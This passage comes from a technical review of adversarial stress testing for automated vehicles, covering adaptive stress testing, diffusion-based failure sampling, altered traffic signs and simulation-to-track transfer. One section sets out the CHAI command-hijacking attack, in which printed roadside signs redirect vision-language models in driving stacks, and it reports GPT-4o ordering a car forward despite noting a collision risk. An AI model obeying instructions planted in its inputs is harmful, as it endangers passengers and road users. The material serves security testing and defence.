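The policy with memory crashed in 30% of runs at the gentlest level, where the others almost never crashed, so Guo and colleagues' conclusion that it was the most robust is hard to accept. The PPO policy without memory never crashed at level 2 but reached its destination in only 46% of those runs, perhaps because it waited too long. Tests at low levels are useful for finding faults like these, which have little to do with an attack.

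The adjustment is also less smooth than the formula suggests. The adversary loses a point for a collision at levels 1 and 2 but gains one from level 3 up, which may explain much of the jump in the table. The effect of a level also depends on the road. At a motorway merge, the rule-based policy crashed in at most 18% of runs against the adversary at any level. In another experiment at the junction, apparently with the same PPO policy and level 3, the collision rate was 96% instead of 44%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

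### Several attackers at once

*Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses attackers that share information. In the original scenario, a car brakes sharply in front of the ego vehicle, which has to brake or change lane. The researchers' own driving policy, trained for this situation, crashed in 5% of runs in SUMO, a traffic simulator. When they trained the surrounding cars, the "red team", to interfere, the collision rate rose to 75% with one attacker and 85% with several.

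The training method combines two constraints. A filter removes any action that would break a traffic rule or cause a deliberate collision. The second constraint is a cost, which the algorithm subtracts from the attacker's reward with an adjustable weight. This cost penalises the attacker for failing to interfere and increases as the time to collision gets longer, so it makes the attacks more dangerous, and only the filter keeps them lawful.

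Part of the increase is unsurprising, because the driving policy had learned to cope with a single braking car and now faced cars that blocked its escape route. With one attacker, plain PPO produced a collision rate of 37%, so the special training method also contributed. But Chen and colleagues do not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. In a scenario where the time to collision often falls below two seconds, two well-placed cars could leave the ego vehicle with no safe option.

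### Adaptive stress testing

None of these rewards takes account of how likely the adversary's behaviour would be in ordinary traffic. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look instead for the *most likely* sequence of events that ends in a failure. The method began in aviation, where researchers used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. It requires four definitions:

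- The state *s*ₜ is everything the simulator keeps track of at step *t*, including the road users and the driving system.
- The disturbance *x*ₜ is whatever the adversary may change at that step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or the error in a measured position.
- The disturbance model *p*(*x* | *s*) is a probability distribution that describes how likely each disturbance is in ordinary use when the state is *s*.
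- The failure set *E* contains the states that count as failures, for example all collisions.

The adversary tries to find the disturbances that maximise

*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*_T−1 | *s*_T−1), provided that the final state *s*_T is in *E*

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, while this is a product. Logarithms solve the problem, since the log of a product is the sum of the logs. The reward at each step is then:

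| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run has ended in a failure | 0, or another fixed amount |
| The run has ended without a failure | −*A* − *c* × (distance by which it missed) |
| The run is still going | log *p*(*x*ₜ \| *s*ₜ) |

Lee and colleagues do not discount later rewards, because an unlikely disturbance should receive the same penalty at the end of a run as at the beginning.

Suppose the disturbance is an error in the measured distance to another car, and the model is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 2 metres. Then

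log *p*(*x*) = −*x*² / 2σ² − log(σ√(2π))

The last term is the same for every error, so it can be ignored when comparing errors at a single step. An error of 4 metres lowers the log-probability by 4² / (2 × 2²) = 2, which makes it e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely than no error. An error of 2 metres lowers it by 0.5, and one of 8 metres lowers it by 8. Because the reduction grows with the square of the error, the adversary does better with many small errors than with one large error. Four errors of 2 metres lower the log-probability by 2 in total, a quarter of the reduction from a single 8-metre error.

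The penalty for a run without a crash has to be large. If every crash loses the adversary at least 30 points and the penalty is 20, the adversary scores higher by doing nothing. With a penalty of 10,000, any crash that loses fewer than 10,000 points scores higher than no crash, and the likeliest crash scores highest. The distance term lets the adversary learn before its first crash by scoring closer misses higher. If *A* is 10,000 and *c* is 1,000 per metre, a miss by 3 metres scores −13,000 and a miss by 1 metre scores −11,000.

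Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that, without the distance term, the adversary may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure. They avoided this by using Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers states it has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. It found collisions with a pedestrian in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

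The term log(σ√(2π)) matters again when runs differ in length, because it is subtracted from the adversary's score at every step. It is about 1.6 units when σ is 2 metres, so a run that lasts 50 steps longer scores about 80 units less even if it contains no errors. Total log-probabilities are therefore comparable only between runs of similar length.

A tester can use the method even without access to the simulator's internal state. Simulators generate chance events from a seed, a number that determines all the "random" values that follow. The adversary can choose the seeds, and the tester can replay them to reproduce a failure exactly. The simulator only needs to report how likely each step was, whether a failure occurred and how close the run came to one. Lee and colleagues were able to test one aircraft system that they received as a compiled program with hidden internal state. They also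 developed a version for regression testing, which runs the old and new systems side by side and looks for likely failures of the new one that the old one avoids.

### The first tests at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic, which the researchers modified to stop for pedestrians in the road.

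Koren and colleagues tried three starting arrangements and found collisions in all of them. In two, the pedestrian turned towards the car, and the researchers blame the pedestrian. In the third, the pedestrian did little more than walk straight on. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb, which left it too little time to stop. The method is meant to find failures like this one, which is likely and has an obvious fix, namely making the car account for pedestrians who are still on the kerb. The researchers conclude that the failure set should contain only collisions for which the car is responsible.

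The reward for each step was −log(1 + *M*) instead of log *p*, where *M* is the number of standard deviations between the disturbance and its average. This substitute ranks single disturbances in the same order as log *p* but changes how several small ones compare with one large one. Under a normal distribution, ten errors of one standard deviation carry a total penalty of 5, and a single error of ten standard deviations carries a penalty of 50. With the substitute, the penalties are 6.9 and 2.4. An adversary with this reward may therefore choose a rare, large disturbance over a series of ordinary ones.

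Koren and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and explores the promising branches more often. Reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur. They report that it also needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but they had multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to allow for repeated runs. Without that factor, the tree search needed about 4.9 million steps for one of the turning pedestrians, compared with 800,000 for reinforcement learning. For the pedestrian who walked straight on, the tree search needed only 18,500 steps, so a simple search may be enough when a failure is easy to find.

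### Mode collapse

In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer give two reasons to search for the most likely failure. It reveals a weakness, and its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. The second reason holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they warn that it can get stuck at a local one. Even the true maximum bounds only the likelihood of each single sequence, not the total probability of failure. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion and a million others have a probability of one in ten billion each, the total is about one in ten thousand.

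A search for the single most likely failure also tends towards mode collapse. Once the adversary has found a way to cause crashes, small changes to that attack usually earn more reward than a completely different one, which would cause no crashes while the adversary was still learning it. Training then makes the successful attack more frequent and the alternatives rarer. To some extent the tester asked for this, because the objective has one best answer.

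A developer usually needs to find more than one kind of failure. If every simulated crash involves the same braking maneuver, a repair may prevent them all but miss another weakness. Kuutti and colleagues found that training several adversaries from different random starts helps, but two adversaries may still learn the same attack. A tester can also reduce the reward when a new failure resembles an old one. This requires a measure of similarity, and a poor measure will reward failures that differ only trivially.

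### Sampling failures with a diffusion model

Another approach is to drop the search for the best failure and draw a representative sample of all of them. If **x** is the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, the target distribution is

*p**(**x**) ∝ *p*(**x**) if **x** causes a failure, and 0 otherwise

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each kind of failure appears in such a sample in proportion to its probability. A tester could produce this sample by running plain random simulations and keeping only the failures, but that could take millions of runs.

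Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model to imitate the distribution. Diffusion models are best known for generating images. During training, the computer takes an example and adds a little random noise in each of many steps:

**x**ₖ = √(1 − βₖ) **x**ₖ₋₁ + √βₖ **ε**

Here βₖ sets the amount of noise at step *k*, and **ε** is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. After enough steps, only noise remains. A neural network learns to reverse the steps, so it can turn pure noise into a new sequence of disturbances that resembles those in the training data. The network also takes as input the safety margin that the sequence should produce, so the tester can request a near miss or a crash.

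At first there are hardly any crashes to learn from. The method, called DiFS, therefore approaches them in stages:

1. Draw many sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them and record the safety margin of each.
2. Set a threshold that a chosen share of the runs, such as the worst 30%, fall below.
3. Train the diffusion model on the sequences and their margins.
4. Ask the model for new sequences with margins between the threshold and zero, where a failure begins.
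5. Simulate these sequences and record the margins they really produce.
6. Lower the threshold to the worst 30% of the new runs, but never below zero, and add the runs to the collection.
7. Retrain the model on the dangerous part of the collection and return to step 4, until the threshold reaches zero.

For example, if the margin is the smallest gap between two vehicles, the threshold might fall from 12 metres to 7, then to 3, and finally to zero, where the vehicles touch. When the threshold reaches zero, at least 30% of the latest batch are failures.

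Delecki and colleagues illustrate the method with two random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. A failure occurs if the second is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. The failures lie in two separate corners, with a total probability of about 3.6 in a million (0.0027 × 0.00135). After four rounds on average, about 90% of the samples from DiFS were failures, and they came from both corners. Without the requested margin, the method took eight rounds.

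They then compared DiFS with adaptive stress testing on harder problems, using long random simulations as the reference. Coverage is the share of true failures with a generated failure nearby.

| Problem | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated moon lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Simulated moon lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
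| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | DiFS | 69% | 98% |

The moon lander is a clear example of mode collapse. The craft can miss its landing pad on either side, but adaptive stress testing found almost only one kind of failure. It had a higher failure rate than DiFS, so a tester who compared only failure rates would have chosen it even though it missed nearly all the other failures. Calculating coverage takes a lot of computing time, though. Random simulation of the lander required two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

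The cross-entropy method can distort the sample in another way. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares it with a diffusion model on sensor errors at a junction. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures of two common kinds and too many of a rare kind. The diffusion model followed the true distribution more closely, and up to 21.34% of its samples caused a collision. In that scenario, however, the cross-entropy method's failure rate was at least as high as the diffusion model's.

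### A commercial truck planner

Almost all these experiments used simple research drivers, so it was unclear whether the methods would work on a planner that a company intends to put on the road. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues, at Stanford University and the truck developer Torc Robotics, published a test of adaptive stress testing and DiFS on Torc's planner. This planner generates many possible paths, selects among them with a hierarchy of rules, and then refines the chosen path for safety and comfort, while separate safety overrides can intervene. The researchers treated the whole system as a black box.

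In the simulated motorway cut-ins, the adversary does not drive the car that enters the truck's lane. At each step, it adds an error to the position at which the truck perceives that car. The disturbance model is a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows with distance:

σ_x = 0.02*x* + 1 metres along the road, and σ_y = 0.00625*y* + 0.2 metres across it

At a range of 50 metres, σ_x is 2 metres, so a 4-metre error along the road has a penalty of 2 units, as calculated above. With the car directly ahead, σ_y is 0.2 metres, so a 1-metre sideways error has a penalty of 12.5 units, 100 times the penalty for the same error along the road.

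The random simulations drew errors from this model without any adversary. The Intelligent Driver Model, a simple baseline, crashed in 40.1% of random runs. The commercial planner did not crash in 2,000 runs, which took more than 26 hours. The arithmetic used for failure-free miles gives 95% confidence that its collision rate under this noise is below 3 / 2,000, or 0.15%.

Both adversaries trained for 1,000 runs and then produced 300 more for evaluation:

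| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing made the truck crash in almost every run. Without retraining, it also caused a crash in all 200 further runs in which the car cut in 5 metres nearer or farther away. But the errors it used were very improbable. On average they scored 1,379 units lower than those from DiFS, equivalent to about 690 separate 4-metre errors at a range of 50 metres. Differences in run length may account for some of this gap.

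The adversary also suffered from mode collapse, producing almost the same pattern of sideways errors in every crash. Some of these errors were unnecessary. The truck crashed because the errors shifted the car's apparent position to the left, yet the adversary also added a shift to the right before the collision. Warner and colleagues later used these patterns to look for the cause of the crashes.

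The collisions that DiFS found came from noise about as likely as that in the random simulations, which makes them more relevant to ordinary driving. Warner and colleagues also describe them as more varied. That agrees with the moon lander results, but nine collisions are too few to show how many kinds of failure the planner has. Four of the nine counted as unavoidable under the braking limit described earlier. The researchers give no such figure for the hundreds of crashes from adaptive stress testing, so the share of the 94.6% that a better planner would have prevented is unknown.

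The low rate for DiFS probably reflects the limited training more than the method. The researchers kept the most dangerous 30% of the runs at each stage, so a completed search should have produced failures in at least 30% of its final batch. But a limit on simulation time allowed only two batches of 500, whereas Delecki and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 runs for each problem. Even so, 3.1% is at least 20 times the highest rate consistent with the random simulations.

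Adaptive stress testing was also sensitive to its settings. In preliminary trials of 300 runs, the adversary caused collisions in 96% of runs when the learning rate, which controls how much the policy changes at each update, was 0.0003. The collision rate was only 3% at 0.001 and at 0.00005. A tester who had tried only 0.001 or 0.00005 might have concluded that the adversary could rarely make the planner crash. Reducing the penalty for a run without a crash from 10,000 to 500 lowered the collision rate to 45% but made the noise much more probable, which is consistent with the structure of the reward.

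### How far the truck results reach

The study shows that these methods can find collisions in a commercial planner where 2,000 random simulations find none. It covers only small variations of one manoeuvre in one simulator. Torc helped to fund the work and employs three of the nine authors. Outsiders could hardly have tested the planner without the company's help, but an independent repetition would still be valuable, particularly because Torc's own product did so well in the random simulations.

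The most important limitation is the noise model, which is an assumed upper bound on the sensor's noise. Warner and colleagues argue that a truck whose sensor stays within this bound should be at least as safe as the simulated one. Setting a bound avoids an expensive measurement and gives the engineers a requirement to design for. However, the model does not cover a sensor that fails to detect the car, or errors in the car's estimated speed or heading.

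A limit on the size of typical errors also does not determine how long they last. The model draws a new error at every step, independently of the previous one, but real errors can persist, for example when a camera is slightly out of alignment. Under the model, a constant 4-metre error at a range of 50 metres adds a penalty of 2 units per step, or 100 units over 50 steps, which makes it practically impossible. If the model instead drew one error for the truck and kept it throughout the run, the total penalty would be 2 units. A persistent error could therefore be fairly common on the road and still look extremely unlikely in the test. Before trusting a ranking of failures by likelihood, a tester should check that the disturbance model allows for persistent errors.

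If the adversary represents a hostile driver, the tester could keep the structure of adaptive stress testing but replace log *p* with a penalty for the effort, skill or risk each move requires. The search would then look for the easiest attack that causes a crash. The results would depend on those penalties as heavily as the truck results depend on the noise model, and there is far less data to estimate them from.

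## Whether failures found on models and in simulation occur on real vehicles

A failure found in testing may not occur on a real vehicle, because a surrogate model may differ from the production system it stands in for and a simulation may differ from the physical world. Warner and colleagues made a commercial truck planner crash hundreds of times in a simulator. The planner was the company's own, so the first difference does not apply, but nobody has tried to reproduce the crashes on a real truck. If a sticker has fooled only a downloaded image-recognition network, both differences remain untested until someone shows it to a car that runs different software.

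The usual measure of success is the transfer rate:

transfer rate = failures that recur on the target / failures tried on the target

The recurrence rates at each stage multiply. If half the failures found on a surrogate recur in the production software, and 60% of those recur on the road, then only 30% of the original failures occur on real vehicles.

The transfer rate covers only false alarms, one of two kinds of error distinguished in the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not happen in reality, so engineers waste time on a fault in the simulator. The other kind, false confidence, arises when the simulator is easier than the real world and misses failures that the real system has. To detect it, a tester also has to run real-world tests of scenarios that the system passed in simulation.

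Practitioners at several companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that how much realism a simulator needs depends on what the tester wants to find out. A simulator that is adequate for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. One participant added that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to fit the vehicle's computer. Even a developer with full access to the original network may therefore be testing a surrogate for the one in the car.

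### Altered traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. It was unclear how many other cars would make the same mistake. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference. They do not identify the four, but list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

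The target was traffic sign recognition, a driver-assistance function that reads signs with a camera and displays them to the driver. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which makes five pairs of car and sign. One car recognised both.

Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks, which use stickers to make a genuine sign undetectable. None of the original teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks. They prepared each attack separately on two surrogate models, the object detectors YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested each of the resulting 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 combinations three times on the roof of an empty car park, in afternoon sunshine and at 5 miles per hour. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

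| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful runs on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 6 of 90 (6.7%) |

All six successes came from two combinations, which worked every time. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, but neither attack could hide a speed limit sign from it. The published transfer rates predicted these results poorly, since the attack with the highest rate never worked. One successful attack worked only when prepared on Faster R-CNN and the other only when prepared on YOLOv5, so a tester with a single surrogate would have missed one of them.

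Three runs per combination are very few. An attack with a true success rate of 63% would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. The zeros together are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours per car, during which the light would change.

The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. The camera therefore had about six times as long to recognise the sign.

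Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts the sales of all five candidate brands, although they tested only four, and it assumes that every car of a brand uses the same system. The four tested brands account for 19% to 30%, depending on which brand was left out.

### Signs that a car remembers

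Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars did something the academic models did not. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most. The researchers infer that these cars store a sign with its location and discard it only after passing that location. They call this spatial memorization.

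When a car remembers the signs it has detected, hiding a sign is harder because the car needs only one good view on the approach to store it. Making a false sign appear is easier because the attack has to work only once. Earlier papers averaged an attack's success over all camera frames, which obscures this difference.

To correct for it, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into *n* segments. Let *h*ᵢ be the share of frames in segment *i* in which a hiding attack works, and *a*ᵢ the corresponding share for an appearing attack. Let *d* be the distance at which the car would normally detect the sign, *v* its speed and *t* the time it needs to memorise a sign. The car then has *m* = *d* / *vt* opportunities to memorise one, and the success rates for the whole system are

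SysHA = (*h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *h*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*) for hiding

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ)]^(*m*/*n*) for appearing

If the attack works in the same share *x* of frames throughout, the success rates become *x*ᵐ for hiding and 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ for appearing. With *x* = 50% and five opportunities, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%, a gap of 93.8 percentage points between attacks with the same frame-by-frame score. Each rate also differs from that score by about 47 points, and the difference can reach 53 points at other values of *x*. These gaps were calculated from chosen values of *x* and *m*, not measured on a car.

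The next step was to print the attacks, measure them outdoors against academic models and apply the formula, averaging over several speeds and memorisation times. The table gives success rates for hiding a stop sign:

| Attack | Same model as in the original paper: frame average | System level | Six other models: frame average | System level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
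| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 shows why the frame average misleads. It hid the sign in practically every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that remembers the signs it detects would register it. The ranking of attacks can also differ between frame and system level. By the frame average, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as effective as its appearing attack on the original model, but at system level the appearing attack scored higher, at 87.6% against 45.1%. Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, so it is not yet known how readily a real car displays a sign that does not exist.

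The system-level average for other models, 12.6%, is much closer to the 6.7% on the cars than the published average was. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. That is plausible, but memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without such a memory resisted every attack and the car that failed to detect an attacked stop sign had one.

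The formula also treats the segments as independent, but sunlight or the angle of the sign may help or spoil an attack along the whole approach. If an attack works throughout half of all approaches and fails throughout the rest, it hides the sign 50% of the time, whereas the formula gives 3.1%. The two attacks that worked on the car succeeded in all three runs, which looks more like this pattern.

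Hiding a stop sign from a robotaxi may be even harder, because its map may also show the sign, whereas no map could have included the temporary signs on the roof.

### Ordinary objects beside the road

Stickers must still work once printed, at a distance and in changing light. Ordinary objects such as rubbish bins avoid these problems and don't arouse suspicion. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for arrangements of bins, benches, trees and hydrants that make a car break traffic laws. Their tool, TrashFuzz, moves the objects, runs the simulation and continues from the change that most affected compliance with a traffic law. Every arrangement must follow published guidelines on where such objects may stand. Only 1.6% of random arrangements of seven objects met this requirement.

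Researchers tested Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator, where it broke 15 of 24 testable traffic laws. Usually it hesitated or failed to move off, sometimes because it had misclassified a bin as a pedestrian and was waiting for the pedestrian to cross. In the most dangerous case, roadside objects overloaded the part of Apollo that recognises traffic lights, and Apollo classified a red light as green. The researchers repeated each test at least three times.

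Sun and colleagues split the laws into 82 specific kinds of violation. Apollo committed an average of 7 of them with no added objects, 13.25 with one object and 19.75 with seven, so about a third of the final number occurred without any attack.

The evidence that these failures transfer is thin. Sun and colleagues placed objects at random in front of Autoware in a different simulator, and it also misclassified some of them, for example a bin as a pedestrian. This shows that Autoware has a similar weakness, but not that the arrangements that made Apollo fail would also make Autoware fail. The bins were also 3D models from a game engine library. A network trained on real streets might recognise a real bin, in which case some of the failures are false alarms. Testers can easily check this by putting out real bins on a closed track.

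### Vision-language models that obey printed text

A driving system that includes a vision-language model can read, so text in the camera's view can act as an instruction to the model. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied this attack, called command hijacking. The attacker can't see the model's weights but can query the model and knows the developer's task instructions. The attacker searches for a sign that works across many images of a scene, because someone at the roadside would not know exactly which image the camera will take.

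One target was DriveLM, a research design that asks a model a series of questions about camera images and then requests a driving decision. The researchers ran it with two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5. They also built a similar application for a miniature robotic car in a corridor. Another vehicle blocked its way, so the right command was to stop, and the printed sign was meant to make the model order it forward. The table shows how often the model gave the command that the attacker wanted:

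| Test | Model | No sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, on images not used in the search | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Miniature car, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Miniature car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

With GPT-4o, the attack on DriveLM succeeded 81.8% of the time on the images used in the search and worked equally well on new images. The effect on InternVL was smaller than the final column suggests, because that model output the attacker's command in a third of the DriveLM cases even when there was no sign. In one case on the miniature car, GPT-4o's output stated that the vehicle could collide if it moved forward, but still instructed it to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. The error was in trusting the sign rather than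 in perception.

A related experiment with a drone's choice of landing site shows that a search can easily produce failures that do not transfer. Signs tailored to a single image succeeded 84.4% of the time on that image but only 48.4% on new ones. Signs designed to work on many images succeeded 72.8% of the time on those images and 71.4% on new ones. A penetration tester should therefore search over several views of a scene from the start, even if the success rate on those views is lower.

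These percentages are based on the models' commands, not on crashes. DriveLM answered questions about still images. For the miniature car, the researchers photographed the printed signs with the car's camera in varied light and scored the model's answer to each photograph. A moving car would take many photographs, and a later command to stop might still prevent a crash.

Burbano and colleagues did not test a deployed robotaxi. In Waymo's design, a misleading sign would have to get past both the faster driving path and the validation layer. That may be difficult, but only a test on the vehicle could confirm it. The validation checks might not reject a needless turn or stop, because it breaks no physical limit and perhaps no law.

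### The same scenarios in simulation and on a track

A tester can measure the second gap directly by running the same scenario with the same driving software in a simulator and on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5. They scanned part of a test site in California and built a detailed copy of it in the LGSVL simulator. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Their search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which leaves 0.4 metres in front of the bumper.

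About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose two unsafe cases, three marginal ones and two clearly safe ones, then ran them on the track with a dummy on a motorised platform:

| Result in simulation | Unsafe runs on the track | Safe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 5 | 3 |
| Marginal or safe (5 cases) | 1 | 14 |

Of the eight runs that were unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe on the track, a transfer rate of 62.5%. In one of those five, the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe on the track. The exception was marginal: the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

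With only eight runs, the true transfer rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The rate also depends on whether the tester counts runs or cases. Both unsafe cases produced at least two unsafe runs on the track, so the transfer rate by case was 100%, although neither case failed in every run. A developer needs the rate by case to decide whether a weakness exists, and the rate by run to estimate how often an attacker who staged the scenario would succeed.

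Part of the disagreement came from the track tests, where an operator started the dummy by hand after a countdown and errors in satellite positioning could shift the car's starting point. To remove such differences, Fremont and colleagues measured the actual conditions in four track runs and simulated each run again five times under those conditions. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not fully reproduce a slight slope.

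The repeated simulations also differed from one another by 1 to 4 metres or seconds. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Before attributing a failed transfer to the simulator, a tester should check how often the failure recurs in simulation.

A simulated run and a track run can also fail for different reasons. In the collision on the track, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Of the other five unsafe track runs, four were planning failures, in which Apollo alternated between yielding and going ahead, and one was caused by a wrong prediction. The diagnosis covered only the track runs, so it is unclear whether the simulated car failed in the same way. If it did not, a repair based on the simulation might leave the real car's fault in place.

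Track tests take a lot of work. About eight people needed half a day to set up this single scenario and another half day to complete around 25 runs.

### Real cars in virtual traffic

Mixed testing puts a real car on a closed track and surrounds it with simulated road users. The car brakes and steers with its real tyres and actuators, but can hit a simulated vehicle without hurting anyone. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure simulation, two mixed methods and real driving in hundreds of matched tests. Mixed reality, one of the two mixed methods, was the only alternative that reproduced the failures seen in real driving, and it came closest to real driving on every measure.

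Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *VP-AutoTest*, describe a large platform of this kind. It works in a loop:

1. Sensors on the cars and beside the track record where every real road user is.
2. A traffic simulator moves the virtual vehicles and lets them react to the real ones.
3. The platform combines both groups on a shared map and sends the positions of the virtual vehicles to the car under test.
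4. The car responds on the track, and its new position goes back to the simulator.

The testers can also use a remotely driven vehicle with a foam body for dangerous manoeuvres. An adversary controls some of the surrounding vehicles and becomes more aggressive if the car being tested copes well. In one test, this raised the share of hazardous moments (time to collision below 2.5 seconds) from 2.64% to 5.80%.

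The car receives the virtual vehicles' positions directly, so its cameras and lidar never have to detect them. The method is therefore better for testing planners than for testing perception. Communication delays also make the positions less accurate. Cui and colleagues give an upper limit of 200 milliseconds for communication with the roadside equipment. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, a delay of that length would shift a vehicle's apparent position by 3 metres.

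One experiment revealed a problem that simulation had missed. Three real and three virtual vehicles had to agree among themselves on the order in which to cross a junction. All six got across, but one stopped abruptly in the middle because another had braked more gently than it did in simulation. This is a small example of simulation giving false confidence, caused by a difference in braking rather than in what the cars perceived.

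A safety driver often takes over before it is clear whether the car would have failed. VP-AutoTest also continues such runs in simulation, with the driving software still in control. In one left turn, the simulation indicated that the software would have passed safely, but this depends on how the simulated oncoming driver reacts, so it has the same weakness as any other simulated result.

Cui and colleagues checked the platform's realism by comparing its runs with fully real ones in five kinds of traffic situation, such as lane changes and roundabouts. The correlation was between 0.985 and 0.993, but they first stretched the recordings in time to line up similar movements. A car that braked half a second late on the platform could therefore still score well, although that delay is enough to make braking unable to prevent a collision in the earlier 20-metre cut-in. The comparison also used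 representative traffic situations instead of the failures that the adversary had found, so it does not show how many of those failures would also occur in fully real runs.

*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects attacks more directly to physical vehicles. The top layer of the platform selects and generates attacks, the middle layer runs them in the CARLA simulator, and the bottom layer passes the resulting commands to real hardware. A tester can start with software alone, then add the vehicle's computer, and finally add the vehicle. The platform includes 23 digital attacks on sensor data and 10 that change the appearance of physical objects. It can also record a driver's brain activity, eye movements and takeovers. The paper lists production cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, Xpeng and Luxeed as compatible, but gives no results for them. To show what the platform adds, its developers would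 have to report how many of the failures found in CARLA recur on those cars, and how many failures appear only on the cars.

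## Finding the cause of a failure and repairing the system

A crash log shows what the vehicle did, but usually not which part of the system was at fault. If the ego vehicle runs into a stationary car, perception may have failed to detect the car, or a wrongly configured control module may have failed to send the braking command. Both faults can produce the same path and impact. An engineer who guesses wrong will change a working component and leave the fault in place.

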